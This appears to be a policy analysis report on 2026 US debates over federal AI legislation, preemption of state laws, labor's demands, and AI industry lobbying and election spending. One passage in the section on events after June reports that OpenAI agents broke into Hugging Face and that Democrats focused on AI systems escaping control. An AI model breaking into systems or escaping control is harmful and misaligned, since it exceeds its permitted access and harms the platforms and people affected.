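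Of the 42 groups that signed the April letter, 22 also signed this one. They were 21 of the original 40, plus Oxfam America. Five of the nine unions and union bodies signed: AFSCME, the AFT, CWA, SEIU and the Writers Guild of America West. None of the four lead organizations signed, but that doesn't show that they liked the draft, since the AFL-CIO had already issued its own statement. ARI didn't sign either, although it opposed the draft and had paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to block state laws.

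The coalition, much like the April signers, asked for a strong federal floor that states could build on. It also answered a question they had left open, what to do about a federal law that protects people but blocks stricter state rules. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the groups insisted that Congress shouldn't displace state laws until it could offer "far stronger protections" in each area. A federal audit rule that was only as good as Illinois's would fail this demanding test.

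The coalition also argued that preemption could keep states from enforcing their laws even without a court ruling. It said AI companies would claim that almost any state law regulated development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before a judge decided. As evidence, the groups cited a California bill to restrict the deployment of chatbots that could harm children. Critics had said companies would have to change how they trained their models to comply with it.

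The cost of litigation is a serious worry for laws near the line between regulating AI's development and regulating its use, such as the rule that employers may use only tested software. It is less worrying for the review rule, because a warehouse operator would struggle to explain how a manager's reading of a scanner log relates to training a model. The coalition overstated its case when it called the draft a "federal ban on state regulation of AI", since states could still regulate how AI is used.

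Very little of the June letter was about work. It mentioned biased hiring in half a sentence and gave far more space to children, deepfakes and weapons. That focus may have been sensible for a coalition that included parents' groups and musicians, but it meant that even labor's allies were mostly arguing about other issues.

### The sponsors' defense

The draft's supporters stressed that they wanted criticism. Besides Obernolte and Trahan, they were Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Peters conceded that the draft wouldn't address every problem and wanted to hear how the people it affected felt, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence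 Act of 2026* (2026) notes that Obernolte and Trahan, in an opinion article the same day, described the draft as the start of a conversation and named workers first among those they hoped to hear from.

They also argued that a law on AI would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bipartisan authorship is an advantage over the three bills that the April signers had probably praised, which had almost no Republican support. A bill to ban robot bosses can't protect workers if it never gets a vote. However, a bill can have sponsors from both parties without the support of either party's leaders, and Bullock saw no sign that this bill had their support.

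Houchin argued for uniform rules, warning that a patchwork of 50 state laws would help China and make innovation harder without doing much for consumers. The June coalition replied that states had passed only a few such laws and had deliberately made them similar. Even if that was true in 2026, states might diverge later, so the sponsors' concern had some basis.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office gave the most detailed defense of the draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The office argued that the draft would apply the best state safety laws, from California, New York and Illinois, nationally. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, so the public wouldn't depend on the federal government alone. The agency in charge would have $100 million a year, up from $15 million. Small developers would not have to follow a California law that requires them to publish summaries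 of their training data.

Bullock agrees with much of this. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and he expects the auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, which he thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to do well. But he considered the draft as written worse than nothing because its preemption was so broad.

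The office also answered the unions' main concern, saying the draft would preserve state laws on the use of AI and general laws on civil rights, labor and the workplace. This is largely right. A rule that applies only to decisions involving software isn't a general law, but the savings clause for laws on the use of AI would cover it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a less convincing claim from the office, that the draft would "federalize" some state laws and preempt others. The draft's text treats both groups the same way.

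The office argued that the three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to review the technology and how courts had interpreted the law. That partly addresses the concern in the April letter that Congress would never update the framework. The June coalition saw three years as a long time to suspend state laws when AI was changing so fast. Congress also often renews temporary laws, so workers couldn't count on the preemption ending on schedule.

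Trahan's claim that the draft "protects workers" is the weakest part of the defense. Apart from the layoff statements and the whistleblower rule, the draft would mainly help the government learn what is happening to workers. It would have been more accurate for the sponsors to say that the draft leaves states free to protect workers, which has some value but falls well short of a national baseline.

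### What happened after June

By mid-June, the draft faced opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which nonetheless called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

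The sponsors responded with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require audits, incident reports and other safety measures from the developers of the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors and gave avoiding a patchwork of state rules as one of its aims.

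The new bill appears to leave out the workforce title. This would make sense as a tactic, since a short bill on one subject is easier to pass, but it also suggests that the sponsors put catastrophic risk ahead of layoffs when they had to choose. The full draft had apparently still not become a formal bill by early December.

The House was slow to act even on narrower proposals. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On September 16, 107 House Democrats, about half of their caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead.

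*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Lieu and Trahan were among the four members who led that effort. Three months earlier, Lieu had helped reject Trahan's draft. They now agreed that Congress should vote on AI, partly because the danger had become more concrete. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Jeffries brought up the breach as the House left Washington. Trahan and three colleagues also argued that voluntary self-audits by AI developers weren't enough.

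The Democrats' call had the urgency the April letter demanded, but it had little to do with the letter's subject. In public, they focused on AI systems escaping control rather than employers misusing them. The two problems can compete for attention, because if Congress has time for only one AI bill, it may well choose the one about cyberattacks.

In November Trahan moved closer to the April signers' position by proposing "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal law. If Congress applied this to AI development as well as use, it would remove labor's main objection to the draft, but it wouldn't add federal limits on monitoring or automated dismissals.

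### A permitting law and a new majority

The most significant bill for the AI industry that Congress passed that fall, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, was about construction. The Senate passed it on November 19, and the House followed on December 1 by 249 votes to 176. It then went to Trump, who had promised to sign it, according to Blum (2026) in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*.

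The act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other energy projects. It also narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit. Little of it is directly about data centers, but they stand to benefit greatly because a shortage of electricity is the biggest obstacle to opening new ones. Congress also set up a program to give local governments technical advice about data centers and designed the act to make developers pay for their own power.

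Blum describes nothing in the act that regulates how employers use AI. Union groups were still among those who praised the act, and its provision on power costs resembles one of the demands in the AFL-CIO's June resolution.

The act was a setback for those who had hoped to use data center construction as leverage for safeguards. Congress made construction easier without requiring any workplace AI safeguards in return. Most House Democrats voted against the act, but 46 voted for it.

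Blum reported that supporters had less hope of passing such a bill in 2027 because the November midterms had put Democrats on course to take control. For the April signers, the change matters most in the House committees. Pallone and Lofgren, who both help lead the AI commission, would normally become chairs of the committees where they are now the senior Democrats. They could then decide from January which AI bills get a hearing, whereas in April the commission could only influence what the minority party proposed.

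Every bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when the session ends in early January, including the FRONTIER Act and the bills on surveillance and automated decisions. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, and the new Democratic majority in the House might pass some. But Trump will be president for two more years, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Labor's allies should find it easier to stop preemption in the new House than to enact a federal minimum.

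## How AI companies and employers responded

The letter drew even less comment from business than from Congress. News coverage included no reply from an AI company, a technology trade group, the US Chamber of Commerce or a human resources association. Even HR Dive, a publication for people who manage staff, reported the letter without an employer's reaction. Businesses may have seen little reason to reply, since the signers named no company and proposed no specific rule.

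What a business wants from an AI law depends largely on which costs it would pay. If Congress required a manager to review every dismissal that software recommended, a warehouse company would pay for the managers' time, while the software's developer would lose money only if customers bought less of it. The developer would pay for any safety tests Congress required for powerful AI models, and those might barely affect the warehouse company. Investors could lose money from either rule if it made the companies they own less valuable. Some large companies have more than one of these interests. Amazon, for example, sells AI and runs warehouses that unions complain about.

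### What AI developers want

AI developers disagree openly about state laws, and they or their executives fund rival networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

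Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the second network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action has fought attempts to preempt state laws, but it does not oppose preemption in principle. Its co-founder Brad Carson said that if Washington came up with a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order", according to an article on Ted Lieu's House website. Carson has also led ARI, which signed the April letter. The letter asks for federal minimum standards that states can exceed, whereas Carson seems willing to let federal law limit what states can require if its own protections are strong enough.

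The two networks argue mostly about the safety of powerful AI models. A developer can support strict safety rules that still let employers use software to dismiss workers. The April signers therefore can't infer from Anthropic's support for regulation whether it would back the AFL-CIO's demands on monitoring or human review.

OpenAI and Microsoft have supported training for workers whose jobs are at risk, partly through their partnerships with unions. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of broader policy ideas. It included aid modeled on the lapsed program for workers hurt by imports, and a tax on AI use somewhat like the one Senator Kelly later proposed. Anthropic offered these as ideas to study but did not endorse them.

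### What investors want

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the network Leading the Future, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Their firm owns stakes in many young companies, which would find it hardest to follow a different set of rules in each state. One of the network's aims is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, Stan reports.

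Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, largely because he had pushed for a strict version of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. But the network supported the law after Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's. The network seems willing to accept a state law that is mild and resembles the others. That would not satisfy the April signers, who want states to be free to write stricter laws that differ from other states'.

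The network has also endorsed Democrats who favor some regulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that the network was backing three whose stated reasons for regulating AI included jobs and privacy. Companies that disagree on preemption can still cooperate on other matters. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbied the White House in 2025.

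### What employers want

The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) has nearly 340,000 members, many of whom would have to carry out any new rules on hiring and dismissal. On June 5, the day after the draft Great American AI Act came out, SHRM welcomed it and a Democratic bill, the Sectoral AI Governance Act, as "important contributions" to the debate but endorsed neither.

SHRM and the April signers both want a federal framework and better research on AI's effects on the labor market. SHRM also supports training and "appropriate oversight" of higher-risk uses of AI, and wanted Congress to hear from workers as well as employers. But it preferred to use standards, guidance and best practices to get employers to use AI responsibly. It said nothing about whether workers should be able to appeal a decision or sue.

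SHRM called its goal a "nationally consistent, workplace-centered approach". Although "workplace-centered" sounds like the letter's request to center workers, a workplace includes the employer, and SHRM named clarity for employers as one of its aims. "Nationally consistent" suggests that SHRM would rather states didn't add their own rules, although it did not ask for preemption.

The draft would not have given SHRM's members consistent rules, because it would have left state laws on the use of AI in force. The White House's March framework would do more to make the rules consistent.

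The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, the state's human review law. Its opposition is better evidence of what many employers think of the review rule than SHRM's general statement is.

Groups representing the AI industry also opposed the Great American AI Act, the Washington Examiner reported. The bill's terms help explain why. States would lose power over AI development only temporarily, while the largest developers would face audits and heavy fines. Those terms would not suit a company that wants light rules and a permanent national standard, whereas labor opposed the draft for nearly the opposite reasons.

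### The claim about hundreds of millions of dollars

The letter claims, without citing a source, that the AI industry, venture capitalists and lobbyists spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2025 pressing Congress to prevent state lawmaking. The table lists three lobbying totals for checking this claim, from Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), Sludge (2026) and Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. It also includes Leading the Future's initial fund from August 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported it.

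| Money in 2025 | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| AI lobbying, according to Bloomberg Government | $130 million | AI policy, including matters other than preemption |
| 11 large technology companies, according to Sludge | Over $105 million | Everything they lobbied on |
| Eight large technology companies, according to Issue One | $71 million | Everything they lobbied on |
| Leading the Future's starting fund, according to Fortune | $100 million | Elections |

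The three lobbying totals overlap, so adding them would count some companies two or three times. Even if the largest total had all been spent on preemption, it would be well below $200 million, the minimum for "hundreds of millions."

Much of the money certainly went to other causes. Each quarter, companies disclose their total lobbying spending and a list of topics, but not how much they spent on each. In the second quarter of 2026, for instance, Meta spent $5.99 million on topics that included children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

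The timing of the spending doesn't show whether it was meant to support the moratorium either. Minkin, also writing for Issue One, found that eight technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, as Congress considered the moratorium. Their full-year total of $71 million implies that they spent about as much in the second half.

The signers could have arrived at $230 million by adding Leading the Future's $100 million to Bloomberg Government's figure. But the $100 million was for electing sympathetic politicians, and the network had not spent most of it by the end of 2025. By June 2026, it and similar "pro-innovation" groups had spent only $22 million on that year's elections, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2025, the network's nonprofit arm did announce a $10 million campaign that fits the signers' description. Its aim was to press Congress for a national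 AI law that would override state ones.

Technology companies spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, some of it on preemption, and their investors and executives prepared to spend a similar amount on elections. The signers' claims about the amount and its purpose are too strong. Their claim that the attempts at preemption had failed is better supported.

### How labor's lobbying compares

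Unions' disclosures don't separate AI from other topics either, so there is no reliable dollar figure to compare with the industry's. Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen, which signed the letter, offer a rougher comparison by counting lobbyists. They counted each lobbyist once for every client with an interest in AI.

By that measure, companies and their trade groups had 5,016 AI lobbyists in 2025, or 82% of the total. Everyone else, including unions, universities and advocacy groups, had 1,094. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most of any organization, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63. Most of the corporate lobbying came from outside the technology sector as people usually define it. The Retail Industry Leaders Association, for example, had 31 AI lobbyists.

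This spread matters more to unions than the size of the AI companies' budgets, because retailers and hospitals would have to follow a law on dismissals, while an AI developer may have no strong opinion about it. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that "everyone suddenly has to take a position on AI".

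The lobbyist counts exaggerate the attention AI received, because the same people lobbied on taxes, trade and many other issues. They are a poor measure of influence, too. Companies had almost five times as many AI lobbyists as everyone else and still could not get preemption through Congress in 2025. Lobbying disclosures also leave out the millions of union members who vote.

Labor's side had little money of its own in the super PAC contest over AI. Axios reported that Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by tech workers and campaigns for workers' rights and AI safety, had nearly $400,000 in mid-2026, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. The comparison is imperfect because Guardrails Alliance is not a union body and unions spend on elections through their own committees.

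### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan, who took the total from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Some reports quote a much larger figure that includes crypto super PACs. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) put the combined total at $250 million, of which $170 million was crypto money. According to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), all outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, so the AI groups accounted for about 2%.

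Donors gave much more than the super PACs spent on candidates. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an Intercept investigation that found it had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

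Not all of the $79 million came from people who wanted to block state laws. It included money from Anthropic, whose allies were fighting preemption. Fortune reported in late June that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from the "pro-innovation" side.

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the contest over Bores, according to The Intercept's analysis. Bores lost, but the spending did not keep AI regulation off the agenda, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

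Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that the pro-industry groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

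### Who paid for the commission's campaigns

The letter's third request, that the House Democratic AI commission listen to labor experts, assumes that the commission's leaders are open to persuasion. Goldstein (2026) questioned this in September in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, after reviewing campaign finance records for The Lever, an investigative news site. Goldstein found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. The spending seemed intended to shape Democratic policy in case the party won the House.

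The commission had drawn similar complaints from the start. On the day it launched, Sludge (2025) wrote that the commission's leaders had some of the closest ties to the technology industry of any House Democrats, including millions of dollars in technology stock. In January, 11 advocacy groups protested to Jeffries about those ties, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026).

The clearest case is Josh Gottheimer, one of the three main co-chairs. According to White, in *Election results*, super PACs focused on crypto or AI spent $512,385 to support Gottheimer, and his campaign received another $105,100 in direct contributions from that part of the technology industry. By February, Public First had bought $300,000 in ads for Gottheimer and was backing another co-chair, Valerie Foushee. The American Prospect (2026) wrote that this presented "at least the suggestion of a conflict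 of interest". Foushee's campaign did not return the magazine's request for comment.

Jeffries has defended the commission in general terms. In a September interview with ABC, he said its job was to work out what needed to be done and present "an aggressive framework" that Congress could act on.

Gottheimer received support from both sides, so it is hard to read as a reward for one particular policy. Leading the Future endorsed him too, and in April the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, asked several Democrats, including Gottheimer and Yvette Clarke, to disavow the network's endorsement. Clarke is the House sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act, so the endorsement evidently didn't require her to oppose regulation.

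Donors also choose candidates who already agree with them or are likely to win. Quartz described Gottheimer as known for pro-business ties, and forecasters rated the seat safely Democratic. Their spending may still buy access, since a member is more likely to take a call from someone who has just paid for ads. It can also influence members who receive nothing but worry that a network will spend millions against them, as one did against Bores.

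The co-chairs' rejection of the Great American AI Act doesn't clear them of suspicion, because much of the industry, like labor, wanted them to oppose the draft. The commission's own proposals will be better evidence. Lieu told the Miami Herald that it would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year. Limits on using software to monitor or dismiss workers would show that the commission had listened to labor on a subject where employers had the most to lose. A framework with strict rules for AI models and none for employers would be harder to interpret, because it might please both Anthropic's allies and Democrats who simply worry more about cyberattacks than about layoffs.
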